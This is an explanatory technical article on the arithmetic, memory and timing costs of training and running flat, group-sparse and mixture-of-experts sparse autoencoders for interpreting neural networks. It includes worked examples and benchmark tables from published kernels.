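# The compute cost of group-sparse and mixture-of-experts sparse autoencoders

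## Sparse autoencoders and how their compute is counted

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to interpret a larger one. As a language model processes text, each layer holds a list of d numbers, called an activation and written x, for every token (a word or part of a word). In the language model GPT-2 small, d is 768. A vision model holds an activation for every patch of an image. The autoencoder learns a dictionary of M entries, called atoms, and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. M is the width of the dictionary.

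Researchers train sparse autoencoders because a network's raw activations are hard to interpret, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, explain this with two hypotheses, that a network represents a concept as a direction in its d-dimensional space, and that it fits in more concepts than it has dimensions by making the directions almost perpendicular. If both hold, a dictionary with far more than d atoms, of which only a few are active at once, should recover the concepts. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, they found an atom whose strongest responses were nearly all to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Google DeepMind (2025) compares its own suite of autoencoders to a microscope, and suggests using it to study jailbreaks and gaps between a model's stated reasoning and its internal state.

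Researchers want wide dictionaries because large models seem to hold many concepts. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) kept the number of active atoms fixed and needed more atoms in total to reach the same reconstruction error on larger models of the GPT-4 family. The Golden Gate Bridge atom came from a dictionary of 34 million atoms. In a dictionary of about 1 million, Templeton and colleagues describe an atom for popular tourist attractions in general, including the bridge. A wider dictionary is not always better, because an infinitely wide one could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one atom each and reveal no structure, as Gao and colleagues point out. Wide dictionaries also take more compute. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, and they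 still describe such suites as compute-intensive compared with simpler tools such as probes, classifiers trained to detect one chosen concept.

### The flat top-k autoencoder

The usual baseline goes back to Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, who tried it on images of handwritten digits and toys. Gao and colleagues brought it to large language models. It consists of an encoder and a decoder:

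z = TopK(W_enc (x − c))

x̂ = W_dec z + c

W_enc has M rows of d numbers, W_dec has M columns of d numbers, and c is a learned offset (b_pre in most papers). Each atom consists of an encoder row, which scores the activation, and a decoder column, which helps rebuild it. Multiplying W_enc by x − c gives M scores, called pre-activations. TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder sums the corresponding columns, weighted by their scores. Training minimizes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². The design is "flat" because TopK selects from all M atoms in a single list.

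In this example, d = 3, M = 6, k = 2 and c = 0, and each atom uses the same direction for encoding and decoding. The activation x = (4, 6, 2) gives the following scores.

| Atom | Direction | Pre-activation | After top-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | −2.4 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 4.4 | 4.4 |

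The reconstruction is 6 × (0, 1, 0) + 4.4 × (0.8, 0, 0.6) = (3.52, 6, 2.64). Its squared error is 0.64, while the squared length of x is 56.

A FLOP is one floating-point addition or multiplication. Scoring one atom takes d multiplications and d − 1 additions, or about 2d FLOPs, so the encoder needs about 2Md FLOPs, or 36 in the example. The decoder needs 2kd, or 12, if the program skips the zeros. The gap grows with M. For GPT-2 small with 24,576 atoms and k = 32, the encoder needs about 37.7 million FLOPs per activation and the decoder about 49,000. These calculated counts leave out the comparisons needed to find the k largest scores.

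### Groups and experts

Group-sparse autoencoders were motivated mainly by the geometry of concepts, not by compute. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that many concepts fill a small region of several dimensions, which a flat dictionary splits into separate atoms. Their example from the vision model InceptionV1 is a set of well-known curve-detecting neurons that all read from one continuous curve manifold. They divide the dictionary into G groups of b atoms each, so that M = Gb, and the atoms in a group switch on or off together. The length of a group's score vector (the square root of its summed squared pre-activations) measures how strongly the group is present. Group top-k keeps the s groups with the longest score vectors. An ordinary sparse autoencoder is the case b = 1 (*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot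 Foundation Models*, 2026).

Pairing the six atoms above in order gives G = 3 groups of b = 2 atoms. Their score vectors are (4, 6), (2, −2.4) and (2, 4.4), with lengths 7.2, 3.1 and 4.8. All six scores must be computed before the groups can be compared. With s = 1, only the first group is kept because its score vector is the longest, so the reconstruction is (4, 6, 0) and the squared error is 4.

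Mixture-of-experts autoencoders are meant to reduce compute. Gao and colleagues had suggested the combination as a way to make much larger dictionaries feasible, and Mudide, Engels and colleagues built one in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Each expert is a smaller autoencoder that holds M/N of the atoms, where N is the number of experts. A router, which is a small learned layer with one row of d weights per expert, scores the N experts and selects e of them for each activation. The Switch design uses e = 1, so only the selected expert computes pre-activations, and only for its own atoms.

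If the three pairs of atoms are treated as three experts, the router uses about 18 FLOPs and the chosen expert's encoder uses 12, for a total of 30, compared with 36 for the flat encoder. The reduction is small because each expert holds only two atoms; it becomes large when each expert holds hundreds or thousands. But if the router picks the third expert, atom 2 gets no score, even though it fits the activation best, and the squared error rises to about 24.

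Most of the differences in compute depend on whether the encoder chooses groups or experts before or after computing their activations. A group-sparse encoder normally scores every group and then chooses, so reducing s saves no compute in the encoder. All three variants proposed by Fel and colleagues first project the activation onto every group. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) independently uses the same order, and *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes the method as ordinary top-k applied to blocks. In a mixture-of-experts encoder, a router chooses the experts first, and the encoder computes only the atoms of those experts.

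*The Router Already Knows* (Bistras and Johnson, 2026) is the most literal case of choosing first. Bistras and Johnson study Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts language model with its own router. They give each of the 128 experts at one layer a dictionary of 512 atoms, and for each token they use only the dictionaries of the eight experts that the model has already selected. This leaves 4,096 of the 65,536 atoms as candidates for each token, and no second router has to be trained.

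A mixture can be compared with a flat autoencoder in two ways. In a width-matched comparison, both have the same number of atoms, M, and the mixture does less arithmetic. In a FLOP-matched comparison, both do about the same arithmetic per activation, and the mixture has more atoms. Mudide and colleagues ran both comparisons against a flat dictionary of 24,576 atoms. Their width-matched mixtures had up to 128 experts of 192 atoms each, while their FLOP-matched mixtures had 24,576 atoms in every expert, for a total of 196,608 with eight experts.

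| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x, x̂ | an activation and its reconstruction |
| d | numbers in one activation |
| M | width: total atoms in the dictionary |
| k | atoms a flat top-k autoencoder keeps |
| G, b, s | groups, atoms per group, groups active per activation (M = Gb) |
| N, e | experts, experts active per activation (M/N atoms per expert) |
| T | activations processed together in one batch |

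### Arithmetic, memory held and bytes moved

A FLOP count does not determine how long a computation takes. Bistras and Johnson timed their autoencoder against a control that stored the same number of atoms but scored sixteen times as many candidates per token. Their autoencoder took 1.10 to 1.16 times as long to train as the control. They did not complete a profile, so the cause is unknown, but the result is a good reason to count FLOPs and training time separately. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, lists three limits on any program: how fast the chip calculates, how fast data moves, and how much memory there is.

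Each entry in a matrix product is a dot product, and NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* counts one multiplication and one addition for each of its terms. Scoring a batch of T activations of dimension d against M atoms therefore takes 2TMd FLOPs.

Weights and pre-activations account for most of the memory held. There are 2Md weights, half in the encoder and half in the decoder. For the GPT-2 dictionary of 24,576 atoms, they take about 75 megabytes in bfloat16, a format with two bytes per number. The TM pre-activations can take far more memory than the weights. Gao and colleagues mostly used batches of 131,072 tokens, for which the same dictionary would produce 3.2 billion pre-activations. These would take 6.4 gigabytes if a program stored them all at once, and top-k then discards nearly all of them. Training also has to store gradients and the optimizer's running averages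 for each weight.

The third quantity is memory traffic. A chip has to fetch each weight from main memory before multiplying by it. Arithmetic intensity is the ratio of FLOPs performed to bytes moved. ATPESC's *Tools Roofline* (2026), from a supercomputing course at Argonne National Laboratory, compares it with the "machine balance", the chip's peak arithmetic rate divided by its peak memory bandwidth. If a program's intensity is above the machine balance, the program is compute-bound, and cutting FLOPs can make it faster. Below the balance, it is memory-bound, and cutting FLOPs without cutting bytes saves no time because the arithmetic units are already idle while data is fetched. NVIDIA's H100 can perform about 989 trillion bfloat16 FLOPs and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so its balance is about 295 FLOPs per byte.

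For the encoder with two-byte numbers, the intensity is

TMd / (Td + Md + TM)

where the three terms below the line stand for reading the activations, reading the weights and writing the pre-activations. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* works out a layer of just this shape, with 1,024 inputs, 4,096 outputs and a batch of 512, and arrives at 315 FLOPs per byte. That is comfortably compute-bound on the older V100 chip, whose balance is 139 for data in main memory. On an H100 it barely qualifies.

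When T is much smaller than d and M, the formula reduces to T, which yields the textbook's rule that a GPU needs a batch of roughly 300 tokens to be compute-bound. This approximation is less accurate for autoencoders on small models. With d = 768 and M = 24,576, the full formula gives a crossover of about 490 activations on an H100, because there are so many pre-activations relative to d that writing them out makes up a significant share of the memory traffic.

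### Training and inference

Training uses large batches. McDougall and colleagues used 4,096 activations at a time, and Mudide and colleagues used 8,192. At these sizes, a flat encoder on one chip is well inside the compute-bound region, so FLOPs are a fair first guide to its speed. A standard estimate, which Mudide and colleagues adopt, is six FLOPs per active parameter per activation, or 12Md for a flat autoencoder. This estimate counts all six computations in a training step as dense, though sparse kernels (GPU routines that compute only with the selected atoms) can reduce the work in all of them except the encoder's forward pass.

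Wider autoencoders also need longer training runs. Templeton and colleagues note that compute scales with the number of atoms, M, multiplied by the number of training steps. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the tokens needed for convergence rose roughly as M to the power 0.6. Together these imply that total training compute grows as about M to the power 1.6, so doubling the width roughly triples it. Gao and colleagues expect the token trend to break at some width, because each atom would otherwise have almost no activations to learn from.

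Inference, or running a trained autoencoder, needs no gradients and no optimizer. In the flat design, it takes about 2Md + 2kd operations per activation. When a researcher monitors a model as it generates text, activations arrive one at a time (T = 1), so the encoder performs a matrix-vector product, which NVIDIA classes as always memory-limited. For the GPT-2 dictionary on an H100, peak rates imply about 11 microseconds to read the encoder's weights from main memory and 0.04 microseconds to do the arithmetic. A group-sparse encoder still has to read every row in this setting, but a router reduces the reading as well as the arithmetic, because the weights of unselected experts don't need to be read. A researcher who runs the autoencoder over stored text can instead batch thousands of activations together, which makes the flat encoder compute-bound again.

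## Sparse decoding kernels and the dense encoder that remains

After top-k sets all but k scores to zero, most of the remaining arithmetic in a training step is multiplication by zero. Kernels that skip the zeros cut the FLOPs of a flat autoencoder by nearly a factor of six. The baseline for a group-sparse or mixture-of-experts design should therefore be a flat autoencoder that uses these kernels.

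### The six computations in a training step

A training step reconstructs the activations and then computes gradients, which measure how the error would change with each weight. This computation uses two vectors, r = 2(x̂ − x), the gradient of the squared error with respect to the d entries of the reconstruction, and u, the gradient with respect to the M pre-activations.

For each activation, a training step needs six products. In the forward pass, the encoder scores the atoms and the decoder sums the weighted columns. In the backward pass, the decoder gradient is the product of r and the scores in z, the latent gradient u is the projection of r onto the decoder columns, and the encoder gradient is the product of u and the encoder's input. The pre-bias gradient, which updates the offset c, requires multiplying u by the encoder weights. Computed as a dense matrix product, each takes about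 2Md FLOPs, which gives the standard estimate of 12Md.

Top-k leaves z with only k nonzero entries. u is nonzero only at the same k positions, because a small change in a discarded score would not change the reconstruction. Every product with z or u therefore needs only k of the M atoms.

| Computation | Formula | Dense FLOPs | FLOPs with sparse kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward | W_enc (x − c) | 2Md | 2Md |
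| Decoder forward | W_dec z | 2Md | 2kd |
| Decoder gradient | r zᵀ | 2Md | 2kd |
| Latent gradient | W_decᵀ r | 2Md | 2kd |
| Encoder gradient | u (x − c)ᵀ | 2Md | 2kd |
| Pre-bias gradient | W_encᵀ u | 2Md | 2Md/T |

The last entry is small because a program needs that product only once per batch of T activations, as explained below. Without it, the total is 2Md + 8kd, and the reduction is

12Md / (2Md + 8kd) = 6 / (1 + 4k/M)

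For GPT-2 small with M = 24,576 and k = 64, sparse kernels reduce the calculated FLOPs per activation from 226 million to 38 million, a factor of 5.9. Widening the dictionary brings the factor closer to 6 but never above it, because the encoder's forward pass still takes 2Md FLOPs.

The ceiling depends on which products a program computes sparsely. If it skips zeros only in the three decoder computations, 6Md remains and the ceiling is 2. An autoencoder without the offset c needs no pre-bias gradient, so its dense count is 10Md and its ceiling is 5.

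### How the kernels work

Gao and colleagues wrote two main kernels. DenseSparseMatmul multiplies a dense matrix by a sparse one, and they use it for the decoder's forward pass and for the decoder and encoder gradients. MatmulAtSparseIndices computes the product of two dense matrices only at chosen positions, and they use it for the latent gradient.

Implementations usually store the selected atoms in two tables, each with T rows and k columns, one for the atoms' indices and one for their scores. In the six-atom example, the activation (4, 6, 2) has indices 2 and 6 and scores 6 and 4.4. For a batch of 131,072 activations with k = 64, the two tables take about 50 megabytes with four-byte indices and two-byte scores. A dense z for the GPT-2 dictionary would take 6.4 gigabytes.

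In the forward pass, the kernel reads each index, fetches that atom's decoder direction, multiplies it by the score and adds the result to a running sum of d numbers. This is called a gather. In the example, it fetches (0, 1, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6) and produces (3.52, 6, 2.64) without reading the other four atoms. A gather is faster when each atom's weights are adjacent in memory, because a GPU reads neighbouring addresses together. In the usual layout of W_dec, an atom's d numbers lie M places apart, so Gao and colleagues store the decoder transposed, which makes each atom's direction one continuous run.

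To compute the latent gradient, the kernel also fetches k decoder directions, but it takes the dot product of each with r. For the decoder gradient, the kernel performs a scatter. It multiplies r by each of the k scores and adds each result to the matching row of a gradient matrix. In the example, where r is (−0.96, 0, 1.28), it adds 6r to the row for atom 2 and 4.4r to the row for atom 6. The encoder gradient is also a scatter, with x − c in place of r and the entries of u in place of the scores.

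Because the pre-bias c is the same for every activation, Gao and colleagues compute its gradient by summing the u vectors over the whole batch and multiplying the sum by the encoder weights once, instead of multiplying each u separately. The product takes 2Md FLOPs per batch, which at T = 8,192 is about 4,600 FLOPs per activation instead of 37.7 million.

With the sparse kernels, reviving atoms that have stopped activating also takes little extra compute. Gao and colleagues add an auxiliary loss that trains these dead atoms, typically 512 at a time, to reconstruct the remaining error. They estimate that this adds only about 10% to the compute, because the encoder's scores have already been calculated. By the count above, it adds 8 × 512 × d FLOPs for the GPT-2 dictionary, or about 8%.

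Gao and colleagues give the sixfold improvement as a theoretical limit. In practice, they found that the encoder's forward pass accounted for much of the compute and the pre-activations for much of the memory. They write that a naive implementation can be ten times slower than theirs at the largest scales, but that comparison includes their methods for dividing the work among GPUs. They published no separate timings for the kernels.

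### What later groups measured

In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues timed Gao and colleagues' kernel against four alternatives on about a million activations, with 524,288 atoms, k = 128 and d = 2,048.

| Implementation | Forward (seconds) | Backward (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch sparse product, coordinate format | 8.35 | not reported |
| PyTorch embedding_bag | 1.87 | not reported |
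| PyTorch sparse product, compressed-row format | 0.87 | 1.96 |
| Gao and colleagues' kernel | 0.84 | 3.62 |
| Meta's xformers kernel | 0.84 | 1.81 |

The three fastest forward passes take nearly the same time because all of them are memory-bound. Lindsey and colleagues estimated the running time from only the number of decoder rows to fetch and the GPU's memory bandwidth, and the kernels reached about 95% of the predicted speed. Each two-byte weight that a gather fetches is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the arithmetic intensity is about one FLOP per byte, far below the H100's balance of 295 FLOPs per byte.

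The kernels differ more in the backward pass. Many activations in a batch select the same atom, so several threads may need to add to the same gradient row at once. Gao and colleagues' kernel uses atomic operations, so these additions happen one at a time. Meta's kernel first sorts the indices so that all contributions to a row are adjacent, and it takes half as long. Lindsey and colleagues still recommend PyTorch's compressed-row format for most uses, because it is almost as fast and lets the number of active atoms vary between activations.

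Fusing operations gives a further saving because intermediate results never go to main memory. In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) built the error calculation into Gao and colleagues' decoder kernel. With M = 65,536, d = 2,304 and k = 128, this cut the time per step from 10.48 to 9.92 milliseconds and left peak memory unchanged. They used batches of only 64 activations. At that size the encoder is memory-bound too, so the 5% gain may not carry over to ordinary training batches.

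T-Tech's *flex-sae* library, from the same group, includes timings for several values of k at the same M and d. Between k = 32 and k = 128, the step time rises from 8.8 to 18.9 milliseconds with compiled PyTorch code and from 5.6 to 8.0 with the custom kernels. Extrapolating the custom kernels' times to k = 0 gives about 4.8 milliseconds that do not depend on k. By that estimate, 60% of the step at k = 128 and 86% at k = 32 goes to work that no sparse kernel can reduce, such as scoring the atoms.

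*Flash-SAE* (2026), one developer's set of kernels, has a decoder 13.6 times as fast as the PyTorch version. If the encoder and decoder originally took equal time, the whole forward pass would be only about 1.9 times as fast.

The largest test used a cross-layer transcoder, a related design that reads the input to one layer's feed-forward block and predicts the outputs of that block and all later ones. Each atom therefore has many decoder directions, and the decoder uses most of the compute. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one on all 36 layers of the language model Qwen3-8B, with 32,768 atoms per layer and 360 active atoms per token. They compared a baseline with three decoding methods on 128 GPUs.

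| Method | Step time (seconds) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, both weight matrices divided by atom | 1.025 | 1.0 |
| Decoder divided by output dimension, dense product | 0.552 | 1.9 |
| Same division, gather with a temporary array | 0.436 | 2.4 |
| Same division, fused gather (embedding_bag) | 0.355 | 2.9 |

More than half of the time saved came from dividing the decoder differently, so that the GPUs exchange only the active atoms instead of full reconstructions and each GPU reads less of the decoder. Skipping the zeros then made the step 1.6 times as fast. By Zhuo and colleagues' FLOP formulas, which still treat the encoder gradient as dense, skipping the zeros reduces the arithmetic about 56-fold. The speedup was much smaller, evidently because most of a step's time was going to something other than decoder arithmetic.

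### When a dense product is faster

A dense product does far more arithmetic than a gather, but it applies each tile of decoder weights to many activations before loading the next. A gather fetches k directions for every activation, even if the previous activation needed the same ones. Lindsey and colleagues think sparse products probably can't reuse loaded weights across activations.

At peak rates, the time for a dense decoder pass over a large batch is 2TMd FLOPs divided by the chip's arithmetic rate, and the time for a gather is 2Tkd bytes divided by the chip's memory bandwidth. The two times are equal when k is M divided by the machine balance, or M/295 on an H100. The calculated break-even is k = 83 for 24,576 atoms and k = 222 for 65,536. For the GPT-2 dictionary with k = 64, a gather does 1/384 of the arithmetic of a dense product but takes about 77% as long.

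Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, measured the break-even k for cross-layer transcoders with d = 2,048. It was about 20, 50 and 100 for dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as wide as d. The break-even k grows roughly in proportion to M, as the formula predicts, but the formula gives 56, 111 and 222 for an H100. The kernel may explain the difference. Draye and colleagues used PyTorch's embedding_bag, which took 2.2 times as long as the best kernels in Lindsey and colleagues' test. Dividing the predictions by 2.2 gives 25, 50 and 101.

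Their library tracks the number of active atoms during training and switches from dense to sparse decoding once it falls below the break-even point. The switch is necessary because the library's default autoencoder uses learned thresholds instead of top-k, and many atoms are active early in training. Top-k fixes the number of active atoms in advance, but Zhuo and colleagues also keep a dense fallback for any layer with too many.

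The same reasoning gives a rough speedup for a whole training step. If each of the four sparse computations takes 295k/M as long as a dense one, the step speeds up by

6 / (1 + 4 × 295k/M)

With k = 64, the speedup is only 1.5 times for the GPT-2 dictionary, 2.8 times for 65,536 atoms and 5.2 times for 524,288. These values are calculated for an H100 at peak rates. A decoder small enough to stay in the chip's cache would raise the speedup, and contention between threads in the backward pass would reduce it. Sparse kernels therefore come close to their sixfold limit only in wide dictionaries, where mixture-of-experts designs could also help most.

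Neither formula includes the optimizer, which updates every atom's weights at each step even if no activation selected the atom. For each weight, Adam reads four numbers and writes three, moving 28 bytes at four bytes per number. On an H100, this update takes as long as the encoder's forward pass when the batch has about 8,300 activations, and about 6% as long at Gao and colleagues' usual batch size.

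### Why the encoder stays dense

The backward pass can skip atoms because the forward pass has already selected the k with the largest scores. The encoder must compute the activation's dot product with all M atoms, because in general there is no other way to find out which k score highest.

One way around this is to structure the encoder weights so that the search is easier. In a product-key encoder, each atom corresponds to a pair of entries from two short lists, and its score is the sum of the two entries' scores. A dictionary of about a million atoms needs two lists of 1,024 entries, so the encoder computes 2,048 scores. The best pairs can only come from the best entries of each list. The research group EleutherAI tried this in transcoders for three layers of the small language model SmolLM 2, training on 0.3 billion tokens. The training curves suggested that the product-key versions would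 not catch up with ordinary transcoders even with more data. Unlike an ordinary dictionary, the pairing forces atoms to share encoder weights. A mixture-of-experts router avoids that restriction within each expert, but may rule out the atoms that fit best.

Even with a dense encoder, a program can avoid keeping all the pre-activations in memory. The interpretability company Goodfire recomputes a step's widest intermediate arrays in chunks instead of storing them, which takes more arithmetic but makes wider dictionaries possible on one GPU. With 524,288 atoms, this cut memory from 44.6 to 22.9 gibibytes and made the step 1.39 times as long. With 786,432 atoms, memory fell from 66.8 to 34.2 gibibytes and the step took 1.31 times as long.

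### The cost of selecting the top k

Finding the k largest pre-activations requires reading all of them at least once. At peak rates on an H100, one read takes 295/d times as long as the encoder's arithmetic, regardless of dictionary width. That is 38% for GPT-2 small (d = 768) and 7% for a model with d = 4,096. A selection routine that needs several passes takes proportionally longer.

Lindsey and colleagues tested selection methods on four A40 GPUs, with 524,288 atoms, k = 64 and batches of 65,536 activations. The forward and backward passes together reached 47.8% of the GPUs' peak arithmetic rate with the default top-k, 53.8% with a faster selection kernel called RTopK, and 65.3% with GroupMax. GroupMax divides the atoms into k blocks and keeps the highest score in each, so it doesn't have to rank the whole dictionary. If the counted arithmetic is the same in all three cases, RTopK cut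 the passes' combined time by 11% and GroupMax cut it by 27%. However, GroupMax is a different selection rule from top-k, because two atoms in the same block can never be active together. It is also unrelated to group top-k, which keeps whole blocks.

Another option is to use an approximate top-k function and accept a few wrong choices. In the same publication, Google DeepMind researchers describe using one from the JAX library that returns a chosen fraction of the true top k on average. Fractions between 0.7 and 0.95 gave them good results. They call the overhead of ordinary top-k trivial, but find it larger when selection ranks the scores of a whole batch together. The A40 measurements suggest that the overhead depends on the hardware and the routine.

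Selection also requires communication when the dictionary is spread over several GPUs, because no single GPU holds all the scores. Zhuo and colleagues have each GPU submit its own k best scores for every token, which is always enough to find the exact overall top k. Gao and colleagues send less by limiting each GPU to about twice its even share of the k places. The DeepMind researchers give every GPU an equal share and compare atoms only within each GPU.

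### Gathering whole groups

A group-sparse autoencoder can use the same kernels, with one index per group instead of one per atom. If a group's b decoder directions are adjacent in memory, the kernel fetches them as one block of b × d numbers and combines them using the group's b scores. The operation count per activation becomes 2Md + 8sbd, the same as for a flat autoencoder with k = sb. With M = 24,576, groups of four and 16 active groups, the count again falls by a factor of 5.9.

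The block format shortens the index table from 64 entries per activation to 16, but this saves little memory traffic because the number of weights to fetch does not change. In the flat design, each four-byte index points to a decoder direction of 1,536 bytes, so indices make up only about 0.3% of the traffic, and each direction is already long enough for the GPU to read efficiently. A kernel could save more by sorting the batch by group and applying each block to all the activations that selected it, as mixture-of-experts systems do with experts. It would then read each block once, but would have to write a separate partial sum of d numbers for every active group of every activation. By this count, sorting reduces traffic only if b is larger than about two to four, depending on the precision of the sums.

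No group-sparse autoencoder seems to have published timings for such a kernel. The nearest evidence comes from attention, the part of a language model that looks up information from earlier tokens. *SeerAttention-R* (2025) describes a kernel that reads only selected blocks of the stored data for those tokens. On an H100, skipping 90% of the blocks made it up to nine times as fast as a dense kernel, close to the theoretical factor of ten. That was with 16 sequences of at least 32,000 tokens each, but with four sequences of 32,000 tokens it was only about six times as fast.

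In that test the dense kernel was also memory-bound, so reading a tenth of the data took about a tenth of the time. A group-sparse decoder saves time in the same way when a researcher monitors a model one token at a time. In training, the dense kernel is compute-bound and reuses each block across thousands of activations, so the break-even of M/295 applies to the number of active atoms, sb, as it does to k.

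## Group top-k selection: the cost of scoring every group

Group top-k needs a score vector for every group, so grouping saves encoder compute only if one group can replace more flat atoms than it contains.

### The forward pass

Fel and colleagues call their designs block-sparse featurizers. Each group g computes a score vector p_g = W_g x + a_g from an activation x, where W_g contains the group's b encoder rows and a_g is a learned offset. Group top-k keeps the s longest of the G score vectors, and the decoder sums D_g p_g over the selected groups, where the columns of D_g are the group's b decoder directions.

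The scores can be negative because cutting off negative scores would confine each group to a wedge of its subspace. The selection uses only the length of each group's score vector because the b directions inside a group are arbitrary. Rotating the directions and the scores together changes neither the reconstruction nor the length.

The three variants differ in how they produce the final scores z_g.

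| Variant | Encoder | Constraint or penalty in training |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | z_g = W_g x + a_g for the s longest, otherwise 0 | limits the overall size of each D_g |
| Grassmannian | z_g = γ D_gᵀ x for the s longest, otherwise 0 | keeps the directions in each group perpendicular and of length 1 |
| Group lasso | z_g = max(1 − θ_g/‖p_g‖, 0) p_g | penalizes the sum of the groups' lengths |

The Grassmannian variant reuses the decoder as its encoder, apart from one learned number γ. The group lasso variant shortens each group's score vector by a learned threshold θ_g and drops vectors shorter than the threshold. In the six-atom example, where the lengths were 7.2, 3.1 and 4.8, a threshold of 4 would shrink the first group's scores from (4, 6) to about (1.8, 2.7), drop the second group and leave the third with (0.3, 0.8). The number of active groups therefore varies between activations,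 and Fel and colleagues match only the average number when comparing this variant with the other two.

### Counting the operations

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a similar design, called SASA. Its main GPT-2 autoencoder has 4,096 groups of six atoms, or 24,576 atoms in total, and activates 20 groups per token. The last column gives calculated values for this autoencoder as an example.

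| Step | FLOPs per activation | SASA on GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Project onto all groups | 2Gbd | 37.7 million |
| Compute squared lengths | about 2Gb | 49,000 |
| Select s groups | comparisons among G lengths | 4,096 lengths |
| Decode | 2sbd | 184,000 |

Squared lengths are enough because they give the same ranking as lengths. A flat autoencoder with 24,576 atoms and k = 120 has the same projection and decoding costs. It doesn't compute lengths, which saves 0.13% of the projection's arithmetic, but it ranks 24,576 scores instead of 4,096.

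Making the list to be ranked six times shorter cuts selection time by less than a factor of six. A program still has to read all Gb scores once to compute the lengths, unless it sums the squares while the matrix product is producing the scores. Only later passes use the shorter list.

Grouped and flat encoders with the same total number of atoms need the same amount of compute. But an encoder with G groups of b atoms needs b times as much compute as one with G single atoms. Fel and colleagues mostly hold G fixed when they compare designs. In their largest dictionaries, with G = 32,768 and d = 768, going from single atoms to groups of four raises the encoder's compute from 50 million to 201 million FLOPs per activation.

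A measured operation count agrees with the formula. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) profiled a vanilla block-sparse featurizer with 1,024 groups on the vision model DINOv3, where d = 768. PyTorch's counter recorded 7.399 billion FLOPs per image of 196 patches. The paper's parameter count implies 12 atoms per group, so M = 12,288 and 196 × 4Md is also 7.399 billion. Without sparse kernels, the decoder therefore multiplied by all the zeros, and selecting groups saved no matrix arithmetic. A training step took 18.497 billion FLOPs per image, which equals five dense products per patch, the full dense count for an autoencoder without the offset c. The counter covers only matrix products, so these figures exclude the operations for computing group lengths and selecting groups.

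### How many flat atoms one group replaces

If a flat dictionary needs r atoms to represent a concept that one group of b atoms can represent, the flat encoder uses r/b times as much compute as the grouped one to cover the same concepts. Grouping reduces the encoder's compute only if r is larger than b.

The SASA paper gives a geometric argument that r can be very large. If a concept's values fill a circle of radius t in a plane and only one atom may be active, the decoder has to approximate each point by a multiple of a single direction. Sixteen evenly spaced directions keep the error within 10% of t, and 158 keep it within 1%. If two atoms may be active, two perpendicular directions reconstruct every point exactly.

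More generally, take a concept that spans q dimensions, and let at most j atoms be active for it. To keep the error below ε, a dictionary needs at least

C (t/ε)^((q − j)/j)

atoms when j is less than q, where C does not depend on ε. For a sphere (q = 3) with one active atom, ten times the accuracy requires about a hundred times as many atoms.

This bound applies only when j is less than q, and flat autoencoders often avoid it. Once j reaches q, q atoms are enough. A flat autoencoder with k = sb has an average of b active atoms for each of s concepts, so geometry alone does not force it to split a concept of b or fewer dimensions. The SASA paper also proves that an ℓ1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the scores, favours extra atoms even when a complete set is already present, but it does not claim the same for top-k.

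An experiment in the same paper measured r directly. Each synthetic activation combined four of 256 features, which had between 1 and 16 dimensions. Every dictionary had 4,096 atoms. The flat columns below give the number of atoms that made up 90% of a feature's reconstruction. The grouped columns give the number of groups that covered 90% of its subspace, multiplied here by the group size.

| Feature's dimensions | Flat, k = 64 | 4 active groups of 16 | Flat, k = 32 | 4 active groups of 8 |
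|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 16 | 2.0 | 8 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 16 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 8 | 17.9 | 16 | 15.0 | 8 |
| 12 | 25.9 | 16 | 22.7 | 16 |
| 16 | 31.8 | 19 | 646.8 | 17 |

The flat autoencoder usually needed about two atoms per dimension, probably one for each sign. A group whose size matches the feature's dimension would therefore halve the encoder's compute, but a group more than twice that size would increase it. The sharp increase in the number of atoms that the covering argument implies appears in only one cell. Four 16-dimensional features need at least 64 active atoms, but k was 32. The flat autoencoder spread each feature over hundreds of atoms and still explained only 47% of the feature's variance, while the grouped autoencoder explained 83%.

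Fel and colleagues tested whether a single group can capture a whole concept. Their toy data had 128 known factors, half straight lines and half curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices, with four factors in each activation. For each factor, they found the group whose activity best predicted the factor's presence and measured how much of its variance that group reconstructed. The three variants scored between 0.93 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect, and a flat top-k autoencoder scored about 0.53. They allowed the flat autoencoder as many atoms per factor as the factor had dimensions, so its low score means that it spread factors over more atoms, not that its total reconstruction was poor. The test doesn't give a value for r, and it compares each design at its best setting, not at equal size.

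*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* repeated the comparison on similar data with equal numbers of parameters. The grouped autoencoder scored 0.77 and the flat one 0.36. Sorting the flat atoms into groups after training, based on which atoms were active together, raised the flat score to 0.65 without adding to the compute needed to encode an activation. When the concepts themselves tended to occur together, this sorting reached at most 0.59, while the grouped autoencoder stayed at 0.77.

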